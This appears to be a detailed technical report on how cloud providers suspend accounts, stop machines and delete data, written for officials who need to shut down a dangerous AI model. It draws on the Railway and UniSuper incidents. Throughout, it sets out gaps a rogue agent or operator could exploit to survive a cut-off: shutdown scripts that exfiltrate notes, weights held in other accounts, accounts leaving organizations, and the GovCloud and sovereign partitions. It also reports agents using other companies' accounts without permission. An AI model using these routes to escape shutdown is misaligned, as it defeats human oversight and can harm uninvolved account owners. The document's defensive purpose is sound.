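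Suspension by a reseller has a much weaker effect. Some companies buy Google Cloud through a reseller, which bills each of them through a sub-billing account and can suspend that account, for example over late payment. Google Cloud says this limits the customer without completely interrupting its active services. The customer can't create new virtual machines but can still access and modify existing ones.

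If the example operator had bought its machines this way, all eight copies of the model would keep answering during the suspension. The operator could also log in and change the model's instructions or copy the weights. It couldn't add a ninth copy on a new machine, and it might not be able to replace a machine that failed, so the service could shrink as machines failed.

A reseller's suspension does not stop a Google Cloud customer's machines. Google emails the customer's billing administrators to announce the suspension, which can give the false impression that the system is off. A request to stop a model should therefore go to Google itself, whose own suspensions do stop the machines. Azure resellers can stop a customer's machines by cancelling the subscription, which deallocates them.

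### What a stopped machine loses

Stopping a machine clears the weights from its memory, but reloading them from disk doesn't take long. A network disk that supplies 1 GB per second would reload the example model's 200 GB in a little over three minutes.

The KV cache, the working record of conversations in progress, normally has no copy on disk. If the service has saved the text of a conversation, the model can process it again after a restart to rebuild the cache, which takes some computing time. If the text existed only in memory, the user has to start over.

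Requests in progress fail. A user who is halfway through receiving an answer sees it break off or gets an error message, and a program that uses the model may simply send its request again. Suppose that each copy of the example model is working on 50 requests when the provider stops it:

8 copies × 50 requests = 400 interrupted requests

If another copy is still running, a repeated request may succeed within seconds, and the user might barely notice.

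An agent that stops suddenly loses whatever it has not saved. If it writes its notes to disk every 10 minutes, it loses up to 10 minutes of work, or five on average. The stop doesn't undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending emails or starting jobs on another company's machines, and those jobs may keep running.

Lost notes can also cause an agent to repeat actions after a restart. If it orders supplies and the machine stops before it has recorded the order, it may order them again. Before restarting an agent, the operator should compare its notes with outside records such as sent emails and invoices.

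Whether a program can save its work depends on how the machine shuts down. When a customer terminates an instance, AWS signals the instance's operating system to shut down, much as pressing a power button would. The system then closes its services in an orderly way and can run any shutdown scripts the operator has written. AWS can't guarantee that these scripts will run, and some of its bare metal instances, which are whole physical computers, don't support this kind of shutdown. AWS doesn't specify which method it uses when it acts against an entire account.

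An orderly shutdown helps an operator who wants to resume work later. It is a risk if the agent is dangerous, because the operator or the agent may have prepared a script that sends the agent's notes to another company's server during the shutdown. The notes are small, so a few seconds could be enough. A provider that suspects this can block the machine's network connections before shutting it down.

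Attached network disks survive when a machine stops, but may not survive if someone terminates it. AWS's *Terminate Amazon EC2 instances* warns that termination permanently deletes every network disk that is set to be deleted with the instance. The default setting depends on how the operator attached the disk, according to AWS:

| Disk | When and how the operator attached it | Default when the instance is terminated |
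|---|---|---|
| Root disk, with the operating system | At launch | Deleted |
| Root disk | After launch | Kept |
| Data disk | At launch, through the AWS website | Kept |
| Data disk | At launch, through the command line | Deleted |
| Data disk | After launch | Kept |

Operators of large services often launch machines with command-line scripts, so a data disk that holds weights or an agent's notes could be deleted with its machine. An investigator who wants the disks should ask the provider to stop the machines rather than terminate them. Termination is also an unreliable way to destroy a model, because the operator can set any disk to be kept after its machine is terminated.

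### One fast region and one slow one

The example deployment has four copies of the model in each of two regions. In this hypothetical case, its operator's account closes at noon, the machines in the first region stop at 12:05, and those in the second run until 16:00. The four-hour delay is an assumption consistent with AWS's warning that closure can take several hours.

| Time | Copies running | GPUs running |
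|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 8 | 64 |
| 12:05 | 4 | 32 |
| 15:59 | 4 | 32 |
| 16:00 | 0 | 0 |

Four copies are therefore still answering for almost four hours after the first region has gone quiet. The computing that takes place after noon is:

First region: 32 GPUs × 5 minutes = 160 GPU-minutes, or about 2.7 GPU-hours

Second region: 32 GPUs × 4 hours = 128 GPU-hours

The slow region accounts for about 98% of the total. Stopping the first region in one minute instead of five would make almost no difference, so whoever is in charge of the cut-off should focus on the region that is still running.

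Users may not notice that half the service has gone. If the operator was using 40% of its capacity at noon, it had enough work for 3.2 copies:

8 copies × 40% = 3.2 copies

If four of eight copies stop, the remaining four can handle all the requests once the traffic has moved to them, provided the eight were using no more than half their capacity. If the eight were at 80% of capacity, there is enough work for 6.4 copies, so the remaining four can serve about 63% of it. The other requests wait or fail.

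The number of copies might rise again while the closure is pending. If the operator has set the service to grow with demand, the second region could start more machines to handle the extra traffic. Suspending the account first should prevent this, provided the suspension also blocks automatic launches.

The public may also lose access to copies that are still running. Many services send all their traffic through a front end, a program that receives each request and passes it to a free copy of the model. If the example operator's only front end is in the first region, users get no answers after 12:05, yet 32 GPUs in the second region stay on until 16:00. An agent on those machines that works from a saved task list could continue without user requests. Someone who tested only the public address would conclude that the model had stopped almost four hours before it did.

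### Railway, May 19, 2026

Something similar happened to Railway, which hosts software for other developers. More than three million users run around 10 million services, APIs and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026).

Railway used machines at Google Cloud and AWS and its own hardware, called Railway Metal. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Railway had moved its customers' workloads to Metal in March 2025 but left its API and database at Google because it considered the risk acceptable. At the start of 2026, it rented more machines from both cloud providers to meet growing demand. It was spending about $2 million a month with Google.

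On May 19, 2026, an automated Google action suspended Railway's production account. In *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) described what followed from Railway's perspective and called the suspension incorrect. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 19, 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects that its API is failing and alerts staff |
| 22:11 | The dashboard returns errors and users can't log in |
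| 22:19 | Staff identify the cause as Google's suspension of the account |
| 22:20 | Stated time of the suspension |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket with Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but all machines are stopped and the disks are inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Workloads on AWS and Railway Metal begin to return errors |
| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
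| May 20, 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | Railway's network carries users' traffic again |
| 02:55 | The dashboard is accessible |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that the API, dashboard and login work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

The first alert came 10 minutes before the stated time of the suspension, and Railway's staff identified the suspension as the cause one minute before that time. Most likely, the stated time is late and Google's action began to take effect by 22:10, though Railway has not explained the discrepancy. Google restored access nine minutes after the stated time, or 19 minutes after the first alert.

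All of Railway's machines at Google had stopped by 22:29, so the shutdown took no more than about 19 minutes from the first sign of trouble. This is useful evidence because Google publishes no figure, but it comes from one customer and from an automated action against many accounts at once. A suspension that Google's staff carry out by hand could be faster or slower.

Railway's service did not return as soon as Google restored its access, because the disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately. The last disk was ready 85 minutes after access returned, and the first machines began to recover after about three hours. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the network delay was on Google's side.

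The restart itself caused further delays. Railway paused new deployments to keep the backlog from overwhelming its systems. Its caches were empty, so it sent unusually many requests to GitHub, a code-hosting site that many customers use to log in to Railway. GitHub began limiting those requests at 02:47, which blocked some logins. Railway had also lost its records of who had accepted its terms of service and had to ask users to accept them again.

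Railway reported an outage of 7 hours and 54 minutes, from 22:20 to 06:14, after a nine-minute account suspension. An AI service in the same position would also have had to reload its weights, but three minutes of loading would have added little to the outage. A provider that suspends an account by mistake should expect the customer to be down for hours, even if it corrects the error almost immediately.

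The outage also spread to machines that Google did not control. Railway's edge proxies, the computers that receive users' requests and direct them to the right program, relied on a list of routes from a control plane that ran at Google. Each proxy kept a saved copy, so requests still reached the workloads on AWS and Railway Metal until the saved routes began to expire at 22:35. The proxies couldn't get new routes, so they returned errors, although the programs behind them were still running. At the worst point, users could not reach any workload on Railway in any region.

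The saved routes began to expire six minutes after Google had restored the account, while the control plane's machines were still off. It isn't clear how long the routes took to run out. According to the incident report's timeline, they began to expire 15 minutes after the stated suspension, but according to another passage, the network operated for an hour. Both can be correct if the routes expired gradually.

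Railway and Google have given different accounts of what preceded the restriction. Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google had not contacted individual customers beforehand. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* noted that Google had issued no public explanation. In June, TechRadar reported having learned that Google had identified a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had already warned the affected users. That conflicts with Railway's account, unless the warnings went to other customers. TechRadar also reported Railway's complaint that Google took nearly an hour to engage, but according to the incident report, Google's account manager was engaged at 22:22.

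InfoQ reported that Railway's customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because the dashboard and API were both offline. One customer made an emergency move to Azure.

Railway has since begun spreading its database across AWS and its own hardware, and plans to keep Google only as a backup. Once that is done, a suspension by Google should no longer make the rest of Railway's machines unreachable. An AI operator that prepares for a provider's mistakes this way also becomes harder to shut down on purpose, because no single provider can take the whole service offline.

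### Stopped or merely unreachable

A stopped machine no longer computes, while an unreachable one still computes but somebody can't connect to it. The effect depends on who can't connect. Railway's users could not reach programs that were running normally. In a disabled AWS region, the customer can't manage its machines, but the machines may well keep serving the public.

| | Running but unreachable | Stopped |
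|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Still holds the weights and conversations | Cleared |
| An agent's work | Can continue | Ends, except for jobs it has started elsewhere |
| Charges | Continue for the machine and its storage | Usually continue for storage only |
| Return to service | When the connection comes back | After the machine restarts and loads the weights |

Losing contact with users does little to restrain some AI systems. A training run needs no requests from outside, so it can continue on an isolated machine and save improved weights to an attached disk. An agent can also keep sending emails or commands if the block covers only incoming traffic. Khanduri and De Arkland don't say whether the programs on AWS and Railway Metal could still make outgoing connections, but the fault they describe was in the routing of incoming user requests.

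A provider may have good reason to isolate a machine without stopping it immediately. Stopping the machine would destroy the contents of its memory, which investigators may want because they could include an agent's unsaved plans or keys to other companies' services. The provider can block all network traffic, copy what the investigators need and then shut the machine down. Until the shutdown, the model is still running and only the network block contains it.

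Error messages do not reliably show whether a workload has stopped or is still running. Railway's dashboard returned a 503 error, which means a service is unavailable, after its machines at Google had stopped. The workloads on AWS and Railway Metal returned a 404 error, which normally means a page does not exist, while they were still running. In both cases, users saw only that the service was down.

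## Regions, linked accounts and other customers' accounts

A cut-off applies to an account, wherever its machines are. A replica (a second copy of a running service or its data) normally goes down with the account even if it runs on another continent. A copy in a different account can keep running, even in the same building, so anyone who orders a cut-off needs a full list of the operator's accounts.

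### Replicas in other regions

Operators place replicas in several regions so that a fire or power failure in one place doesn't take down the whole service, but the replicas usually belong to one account. When a customer closes an AWS account, the closure applies in every region, though it may take hours to reach them all. Both halves of the example deployment would stop, and the operator would lose access to the two network disks and the nightly snapshots.

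Spreading a service over several zones doesn't help either. A zone is one or more data centers within a region, with their own power and cooling. Google suspended the hosting company Railway in May 2026. According to Khanduri and De Arkland, Railway ran its databases across several zones, and the suspension still took them offline.

### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computing at Google Cloud in May 2024, including the duplicates it kept for safety. The loss was accidental and the fund's Google account stayed open throughout, but the case is useful here because both companies published what disappeared and what survived.

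Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the problem to early 2023, when Google staff used an internal tool to set up a "private cloud" (a group of machines on a Google service that runs VMware's virtual machine software) for UniSuper. The staff left one field blank, so the system set a fixed term of one year and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning, because Google sends one only when a customer asks for the deletion.

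The companies' statements differ on how far apart the duplicates were. In a joint statement with Google on May 8, UniSuper (2024) wrote that it had duplicates in two "geographies" and that the deletion had reached both. Google later described one private cloud across two zones of a single region. UniSuper has since added a note that Google's account clarifies the joint statement, so Google's version is probably correct. The case is therefore good evidence that duplicates in two zones can disappear together, but weaker evidence that duplicates in two regions can.

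According to Google, the deletion did not affect UniSuper's other private clouds, its projects, or the backups it kept in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. Those backups were in the same region as the deleted machines but in a different service. If Google had suspended the billing account that paid for everything, UniSuper would probably have lost access to the Cloud Storage backups too, and would have had to rely on the backups it also kept with another provider.

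UniSuper (2024) also published dated updates on the recovery.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2 | UniSuper tells members about the disruption |
| May 9 | Members can log in and see their balances |
| May 10 | Members can request lump-sum withdrawals online |
| May 13 | The mobile app and most online services are back |
| May 15 | All services for members are back |

The recovery took 13 days from the first announcement, and UniSuper (2025) later said its systems were fully restored "within 14 days". According to the joint statement, the other provider's backups "minimised" data loss, but the 2025 review found that UniSuper had lost no member data.

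An AI service might recover much faster from a similar deletion. UniSuper had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with databases and applications. The example operator has eight machines that all run the same program, and the model's weights fit in one 200 GB file.

### How much one cut-off covers

A provider can act against one of a customer's units or, in some cases, against a larger unit that covers several of them.

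| Unit cut off | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One Google project | Workloads in that project | The operator's other projects |
| A Google billing account | Every project it pays for | Projects that another billing account pays for |
| One Azure subscription | Virtual machines in that subscription | Other subscriptions in the same tenant |
| One AWS member account | That account's services, subject to the doubts about AWS described earlier | Other accounts in the organization |

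Google Cloud can suspend a billing account over suspected fraud, missed payments or a breach of its terms. This is more thorough than suspending individual projects if the operator has spread a model over many projects and nobody outside the company has a complete list. However, Google lets customers change which billing account pays for a project, so an operator with a second account in good standing might be able to move its projects there and restart them. To keep a particular model off, an official should also ask Google to suspend the project that runs it.

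Suspending only the project has a different weakness. If the operator belongs to a Google Cloud organization, the organization's administrators still have full control over its other projects. They could set up the service again in one of those, as long as they have a copy of the weights outside the suspended project.

Google can also bar an individual developer from Google Cloud for repeated violations without cutting off the developer's Gmail or other Google services. A project keeps running if it has another active owner.

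On Azure, the larger unit is the tenant, an organization's directory of the people and programs that can sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Each subscription relies on one tenant, but a tenant can serve many subscriptions. The machines and disks belong to the subscriptions. If Microsoft disables one subscription, the operator can still use the others and may be able to create a new one.

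An order to stop a model on Azure should name each subscription and ask Microsoft to disable it. Blocking the tenant's sign-ins instead would lock the operator's staff out of every subscription at once, and probably out of Microsoft's office software too, but a model that is already running doesn't need anyone to sign in.

An AWS organization has one management account and any number of member accounts. The management account can close member accounts if the organization has all of AWS's management features turned on. If the organization is set up only to combine the accounts' bills, someone has to sign in to each member account to close it.

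Closing one member account leaves the rest of the organization running. AWS doesn't explain in its closure guide what happens to member accounts if it suspends the management account, so a request to AWS should list every account it is meant to cover.

The list can also go out of date, because accounts can leave an organization. AWS lets a customer remove an account created within an organization once it is at least four days old, so an older account could leave shortly before a cut-off and continue as a standalone account. Whoever compiles the list should include accounts that have left recently.

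### Copies and permissions in a second account

Companies often keep backups in a separate account, so that an intruder who takes over the main one can't delete them. This also protects the backups if the provider terminates the main account. If the example operator copied its nightly snapshots to a second AWS account, each copy would still hold 200 GB of recoverable weights after the first account closed. The operator could then rent machines through the second account and start the model again.

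A customer can give another account permission to use a snapshot without copying it to that account. AWS says that after an account closes, requests from other accounts to use the closed account's services "should fail", even if the customer had given them permission. The permissions remain and work again if the customer reopens the account.

In the table below, account A closes and account B is the operator's other account. Except for the sharing case, the effects are inferences from AWS's general rule and from how the parts work.

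| Arrangement before A closes | Effect after A closes |
|---|---|
| B has its own copy of a snapshot | B can still build a machine from it |
| A shares a snapshot that B has not copied | B should lose access |
| B has a copy, but only A has the key to decrypt it | B keeps the copy but should be unable to start a machine from it |
| B's machines load the weights from A's storage | Models already in memory keep running, but new copies can't load |
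| A program in A has an access key that B issued | The key still works for anyone who has a copy of it |

The fourth arrangement can mislead an inspector. Suppose that the example operator runs four copies of the model in account B, and that they load their weights from a storage bucket in account A. When A closes, those four copies still have 800 GB of weights in GPU memory:

4 copies × 200 GB = 800 GB

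Machines in account B that have already loaded model weights from account A can keep answering users after A is closed, for as long as they stay on. If a machine restarts, it can't load the weights again unless B has another copy. The operator may therefore save the weights from memory to a disk in B.

AWS's guide says that requests "should fail" once an account is closed, but it does not say the same about suspended accounts. Someone who orders a suspension should therefore have the provider confirm that other accounts can no longer read the operator's storage. If they still can, the operator could use account B to copy the weights out.

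Closing one account can also disrupt others that rely on its domain name. AWS sends important messages about each account, including those needed to recover it, to the email address of its root user, the identity with full control. *Close an Amazon Web Services account*, AWS's guide for customers in China, warns that these addresses may use a domain registered in the account being closed. If they do, AWS suspends the domain and the root users stop receiving email, including for member accounts that are still open. AWS permanently deletes the domain after 30 days.

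The other accounts' machines would keep running in that case, but the operator could have trouble getting back into an account if it lost the password. A cooperating operator should change the email addresses before it closes anything.

### AWS's limit on closing accounts

An operator that has agreed to shut down may have to close many accounts, and AWS limits how many member accounts a customer can close in any 30 days. The limit is 20% of member accounts or 250, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1,000. Some copies of AWS's closure guide give an outdated limit of 10% of member accounts, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. AWS's *Document history for the Account Management User Guide* records that the company corrected the old percentage and minimum on its troubleshooting page on June 23, 2026.

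The difference is large for an organization with 200 member accounts. Under the old figures, the customer could close:

200 accounts × 10% = 20 accounts in 30 days

It would have needed at least ten batches, with the last one no earlier than day 270. Under the current figures, the percentage gives:

200 accounts × 20% = 40 accounts

The limit is 250 because that is higher than 40, so the customer can close all 200 accounts within the same 30 days. According to the European edition of AWS's quota list, the percentage matters only for organizations with more than 1,250 member accounts. A customer with 2,000 member accounts could close 400 of them in the first 30 days.

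Two other limits affect how fast the customer can work through the list. If it uses a script, AWS accepts about one closure request every 20 seconds:

200 accounts × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

AWS also allows only three closures to be in progress at once. AWS's *CloseAccount*, the instructions for closing accounts by script, tells customers to wait a few minutes for each closure to finish. If each one takes three minutes:

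200 accounts ÷ 3 at a time × 3 minutes = 200 minutes

The operator should first close the accounts that run the model, because the last account on the list might stay open for more than three hours.

AWS allows the root user of a member account to close it from the account's own settings page, but its documents don't fully settle whether the 30-day limit applies to these closures. An older post on the AWS operations blog describes the limit as covering accounts that a customer closes "centrally", which suggests that closures from the settings page don't count. The current documents differ on what happens once a customer reaches the limit. In its quota list AWS says that the customer can close additional accounts or wait, while in *CloseAccount* it says that the customer can't close any more. The most likely reading is that the limit applies only to closures from the management account, in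 which case both statements can be true.

AWS automatically adds a policy to organizations created through its website after July 10, 2026. The policy prevents member accounts from closing themselves or leaving the organization, though the customer can change it from the management account. It also makes it harder for an agent that has taken over a member account to move that account out of the customer's control.

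The limit almost certainly doesn't apply to AWS itself. It covers what customers can do, and AWS (2025) treats suspension by AWS as a separate state from closure by a customer. AWS publishes no maximum number of accounts it can suspend at once. In an emergency, an official should ask AWS to suspend the accounts rather than wait for the operator to close them.

If the operator is uncooperative or has lost control of its keys, the management account is another reason to involve AWS. A customer can't close its management account while any member account is active, so it has to close that account last. Until then, anyone who controls the management account can create new accounts. AWS accepts a request to create an account every 10 seconds, but a request to close one only every 20 seconds.

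An operator can't escape this way indefinitely. Closed accounts count toward the organization's maximum for 90 days, so an organization already at its maximum can't add more. New accounts also typically start with little or no access to large GPUs. But if an agent might have the management account's keys, AWS should suspend that account first and the member accounts immediately after.

### China, GovCloud and the European Sovereign Cloud

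Closing an AWS account in the standard regions doesn't necessarily affect what the same company runs in China, GovCloud or the European Sovereign Cloud. AWS divides its regions into groups called partitions. According to AWS's *Partitions*, each partition has its own system for checking identities, and tools that copy data between regions work only within one partition. An operator can add a replica in Japan to its standard account, but to add one in China it has to open a separate account there and copy the model without those tools.

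| Part of AWS | Relation to a standard account |
|---|---|
| Standard regions | The same account works in all of them |
| China | Separate account |
| GovCloud | Separate account, linked to a standard one for billing |
| European Sovereign Cloud | Separate account |

Two Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate the AWS regions in China. A request to stop a model there would probably have to go to them as well as to AWS. The account closure process is otherwise much the same as elsewhere, with the same limit on closing member accounts.

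The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 for customers who want their data and the staff who handle it to stay in the European Union. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), a guide by a cloud consultancy, explains that customers need separate accounts, organizations and credentials, and get separate invoices. Private network connections between AWS regions don't extend to it, so engineers have to link it to other regions as if it belonged to a different company.

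Machines in the Sovereign Cloud also can't fetch packaged software from a customer's existing store in AWS's standard Frankfurt region. An AI operator would have to keep another copy of its serving software, and probably of the weights, in the Sovereign Cloud. That makes the European service more likely to keep working after the standard account closes. It could still fail as Railway's service did if it depends on the standard account for something else, such as a list of users.

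GovCloud is a partial exception because each GovCloud account is linked to a standard account. AWS says in *CloseAccount* that closing the standard account also closes the GovCloud account, but its GovCloud guide allows for the delay described earlier, during which machines can keep running. Someone who needs a GovCloud model to stop should ask AWS to act directly on the GovCloud account.

The link between a GovCloud account and its standard account is easy to overlook because AWS recommends that customers open a new standard account solely for GovCloud billing. An inspector who looks at such an account would find no machines, even if the linked GovCloud account runs dozens. Any organization the operator has in GovCloud is also separate from its organization in the standard regions, so a list of accounts from one will not cover the other.

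### Models that the provider serves

Cloud providers also sell direct access to AI models. A customer sends requests to the provider's model service, such as Amazon Bedrock on AWS, and pays per request, without renting a GPU or handling the weights. The company that made the model and the companies that use it may all have accounts with the provider, but the model may not run in any of those accounts.

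AWS runs the models on Bedrock in accounts that its own staff own and operate. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into those accounts, which the developer cannot access afterwards. Closing the developer's own AWS account would not by itself remove the model from Bedrock. AWS would have to withdraw the model, which it can do without the developer's help, though its contract with the developer may limit when it can do so.

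Cutting off one Bedrock customer has a much smaller effect, because the model stays available to everyone else. This is enough to stop a particular company from using the model through Bedrock, but it doesn't help if the model itself is the danger.

An operator can also upload its own weights to Bedrock, or train an existing model further on its own data. AWS reserves these private versions for the customer that created them. Closing the account should end access to them, as it does to the account's other services.

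Some models in a provider's catalog run on another company's machines. When Anthropic's Claude models became available through Microsoft's Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic ran them on its own infrastructure, and Microsoft provided access and billing. Under this arrangement, Microsoft can remove the model from its catalog or cut off a customer, but only Anthropic and the companies that supply its machines can stop the model from running.

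Before asking for a model to be withdrawn, an official should find out which company runs it. If the example operator had supplied its model to Bedrock, AWS could stop all 64 of the operator's GPUs and other Bedrock customers would still get answers from the same weights.

### Accounts that belong to someone else

A model can also run in an account that has no connection to the operator's. The operator may have sold the weights to another company, which runs them on machines it rents. Cutting off the operator doesn't affect that company's account, even if both use the same provider.

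The operator might also open a new account. AWS doesn't let a customer reuse a closed account's email address as the main address of another account, but the operator can easily use a different one. A provider that wants to keep an operator out has to check new customers for other links to the old account, such as the same payment card or company name.

An AI agent may use other people's accounts without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used accounts belonging to other companies' customers. Closing the operator's account would therefore not have covered every place the agents were active.

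The owners of such accounts are victims and may not know that anything is wrong. AWS can apparently suspend an account over a security risk even if the customer is not at fault. Suspending a victim's whole account could take down a business that has broken no rules, so it is usually better to isolate the affected machines and have the owner replace the account's access keys. If the account is with a different provider, the operator's provider has no power over it and can only pass on a warning.

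## Stored weights, snapshots and backups after the cut-off

After a provider stops every machine in an account, it keeps the weights files and snapshots for a grace period and then deletes them. During that period, the operator can pay, appeal or reopen the account. The grace period can be as short as one day on Azure, while Google keeps a suspended project for nine months before marking it for deletion.

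### How long each provider keeps the data

| Cut-off | How long the data stays | What the provider does next |
|---|---|---|
| AWS suspends an account | No general period; 30 days for an unpaid bill | Closes the account if the bill is still unpaid |
| Customer closes an AWS account | 90 days | Deletes content and resources |
| AWS terminates without cause | At least 30 days | May delete |
| AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request | No promise | May delete immediately |
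| Microsoft disables an Azure subscription | 1 to 90 days, depending on its type | Deletes permanently |
| Customer cancels an Azure subscription | 30 to 90 days | Deletes permanently |
| Google suspends a project over its policies | Nine months | Marks the project for deletion |
| Google suspends a billing account | No fixed period | May remove some resources |
| Customer shuts down a Google project | 30 days, or possibly 7 for storage buckets | Deletes permanently |
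| A Google Cloud contract ends | Up to 30 days for recovery | Deletes within a further 180 days |

AWS's 90-day period comes from its guide to closing an account, which calls it the post-closure period. The 30-day promise is in the AWS Customer Agreement and excludes termination for cause. The service terms, last updated in May 2026, add that after an account closes, AWS will delete content in accordance with its technical documentation. These terms prevail over the agreement if the two conflict, so an operator could argue that it is entitled to the full 90 days whatever the reason for the closure. But AWS wrote the guide for customers who close their own accounts, so that argument is unreliable for an operator facing termination for cause.

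AWS does not promise to keep data after terminating for cause, but that does not commit it to deleting the data. It could delete the weights the same day or leave them for months. An official who wants the weights kept or deleted should ask AWS for that explicitly.

Microsoft gives several overlapping periods for deleting data. A subscription can stay disabled for 1 to 90 days, and Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days after a cancellation before permanently deleting the data. Microsoft says that customers who end a subscription or let it expire get 90 days in a "limited-function account", except on free trials, and that it then deletes everything, including cached and backup copies, within another 90 days. It says the overall maximum is 180 days, unless the law authorizes or requires it to keep the data longer. Whoever plans the cut-off should ask Microsoft which period applies to the operator's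 type of subscription, because the one-day minimum would leave almost no time to object.

When Google suspends a project for breaking its policies or terms, Google Cloud marks the project for deletion after nine months, even if it still has an owner, and fully deletes it about 30 days later. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, resources in Cloud Storage may be gone seven days after a project shuts down. Weights in a bucket could therefore disappear about three weeks before weights on a disk in the same project.

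Google sets no fixed date for removing resources after it suspends a billing account. If the account stays invalid for "a protracted period", Google might remove some resources from the attached projects, and the operator can't recover the removed resources.

### Google's deletion stages

Google Cloud has published a detailed account of what happens after a deletion request. The times in the table are all counted from the request, so the 180-day total includes the earlier stages.

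| Stage | What Google does | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Marks the data for deletion | Usually at once; the target is within 24 hours |
| Recovery | Keeps the data in case the request was a mistake | Up to 30 days |
| Active systems | Deletes the data from its production servers | About two months |
| Backups | Lets its backup copies expire | Up to 180 days |

The active stage takes weeks because of how Google stores data. Its production servers may hold several copies of one file, sometimes in several data centers. In most products, Google marks the space as available and overwrites it over time. Rewriting large tables to remove a few entries takes a lot of computing, so Google does it at regular intervals. Two months is typically enough for two major rounds.

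Google's own backups take even longer to delete. Google makes these snapshots of whole systems daily, weekly and monthly in case it loses an entire data center. It overwrites each backup when the whole backup retires, and does not remove one customer's files before then. These backups are separate from the example operator's nightly snapshots, which are customer data and should be deleted with the project.

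A failed drive may still have weights on it when staff remove it. Google overwrites retired drives with zeros, checks that they are empty, and crushes or shreds any it cannot erase. Microsoft erases or destroys failed drives before they go back to the manufacturer.

The contract allows more time than the guide. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the customer instructs Google to delete all remaining data when the service ends. Google has a recovery period of up to 30 days and then up to 180 days to comply:

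30 days + 180 days = 210 days

A suspension doesn't start this clock, because the addendum counts any period of suspension as part of the contract's term.

Suppose that the example deployment runs on Google Cloud, that Google suspends its project over a policy violation on March 1, 2027, and that nobody appeals. The nine months end on December 1, which is 275 days later:

275 days + 180 days = 455 days, or about 15 months

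| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Google suspends the project |
| December 1, 2027 | Google marks it for deletion |
| December 31, 2027 | The recovery period ends |
| About February 1, 2028 | The weights are gone from active systems |
| May 29, 2028 | The last backup copies expire |

The total of 455 days is an inference from Google's guide to suspended projects and its guide to deletion. It assumes that the 180 days begin when Google marks the project. If the contract's 210 days apply instead, the total is 485 days and the last copy could remain until June 28, 2028.

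The other providers delete data faster. If the operator closed an AWS account on March 1, AWS would begin deleting data after May 30, though its closure guide gives no completion date. Microsoft's 180 days, counted from the same date, would end on August 28.

### Who can read the data and what can be restored

| State | Can the operator read the data? | How the data becomes usable again |
|---|---|---|
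| AWS account suspended | No | AWS reinstates the account |
| AWS account closed | No | Reopening within 90 days, if AWS receives full payment within 30 |
| AWS contract ended without cause, first 30 days | Yes, if it has paid everything due | The operator copies the data elsewhere |
| Azure subscription disabled | Yes | Microsoft reactivates the subscription |
| Google project suspended | No | Google accepts an appeal |
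| Google project marked for deletion | No | Restoration within about 30 days |
| Deleted from active systems | No | The operator has no way to restore it |

Azure is the exception that matters most. In a disabled subscription, storage is read-only and Microsoft lets the customer retrieve or delete resources. The operator has lost its machines but can probably still download the weights. At 1 gigabit per second, this would take less than half an hour:

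200 GB × 8 = 1,600 gigabits

1,600 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Microsoft blocks operations that "take an action", so some ways of exporting a disk may fail. But the limited-function account exists so that customers can extract their data. If a cut-off is meant to keep the weights from the operator, an official should ask Microsoft to block reading as well.

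The contracts limit what the provider's staff may do with the files. AWS may not access or use a customer's content except to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding order, so an official can't expect AWS staff to search the operator's snapshots for a dangerous model just because someone asks. AWS also has to tell the operator about an order for its content unless the law or the order forbids that. An investigator who needs secrecy should therefore make sure the order forbids AWS from telling the operator.

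AWS (2025) promises stricter limits on disclosure in its European Sovereign Cloud. It says it will try to redirect government requests to the customer, challenge orders that conflict with EU law or are too broad, and disclose only the minimum necessary. AWS would therefore probably not hand over a model's weights in response to an order for an agent's notes.

Restoring a project brings back stored data but takes time. Google disconnects the billing account when a customer shuts down a project, and the customer has to relink it by hand, sometimes after waiting a few hours. Services can take up to 36 hours to work fully, and some sign-in tools need one to three days. If the example operator restored its project on day 20, the weights on its disks would probably return, but anything in a bucket might already be gone.

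### What happens when someone disables or deletes a key

Providers can use cryptographic erasure to make data unreadable without finding every copy. They encrypt the data when they store it, and later delete the only key that can decrypt it. Google uses this method in Cloud Storage, with keys that either Google or the customer supplies. The weights in a bucket may therefore become unrecoverable well before Google overwrites the last encrypted copy in its backups.

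AWS customers can do the same through its Key Management Service (KMS). Suppose that the example operator runs on AWS, encrypts both disks and keeps each nightly snapshot for 30 days:

2 disks × 30 nights = 60 snapshots

According to AWS, snapshots of an encrypted disk are automatically encrypted. Deleting the keys would make the two disks and all 60 snapshots unreadable, without anyone having to delete them individually.

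However, disabling a key doesn't stop a running machine from using its disk. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that each disk has two keys, which work as follows:

1. The operator creates an encrypted disk and chooses a KMS key. KMS generates a second key, called a data key, and AWS stores an encrypted copy of it with the disk.
2. When the operator attaches the disk to a machine, AWS uses the KMS key to decrypt the data key and places the result in the host's Nitro hardware, which encrypts everything that passes between the machine and the disk.
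3. The hardware keeps the data key for as long as the disk is attached and doesn't need the KMS key again.
4. When the operator detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. The next attachment fails if the KMS key is disabled.

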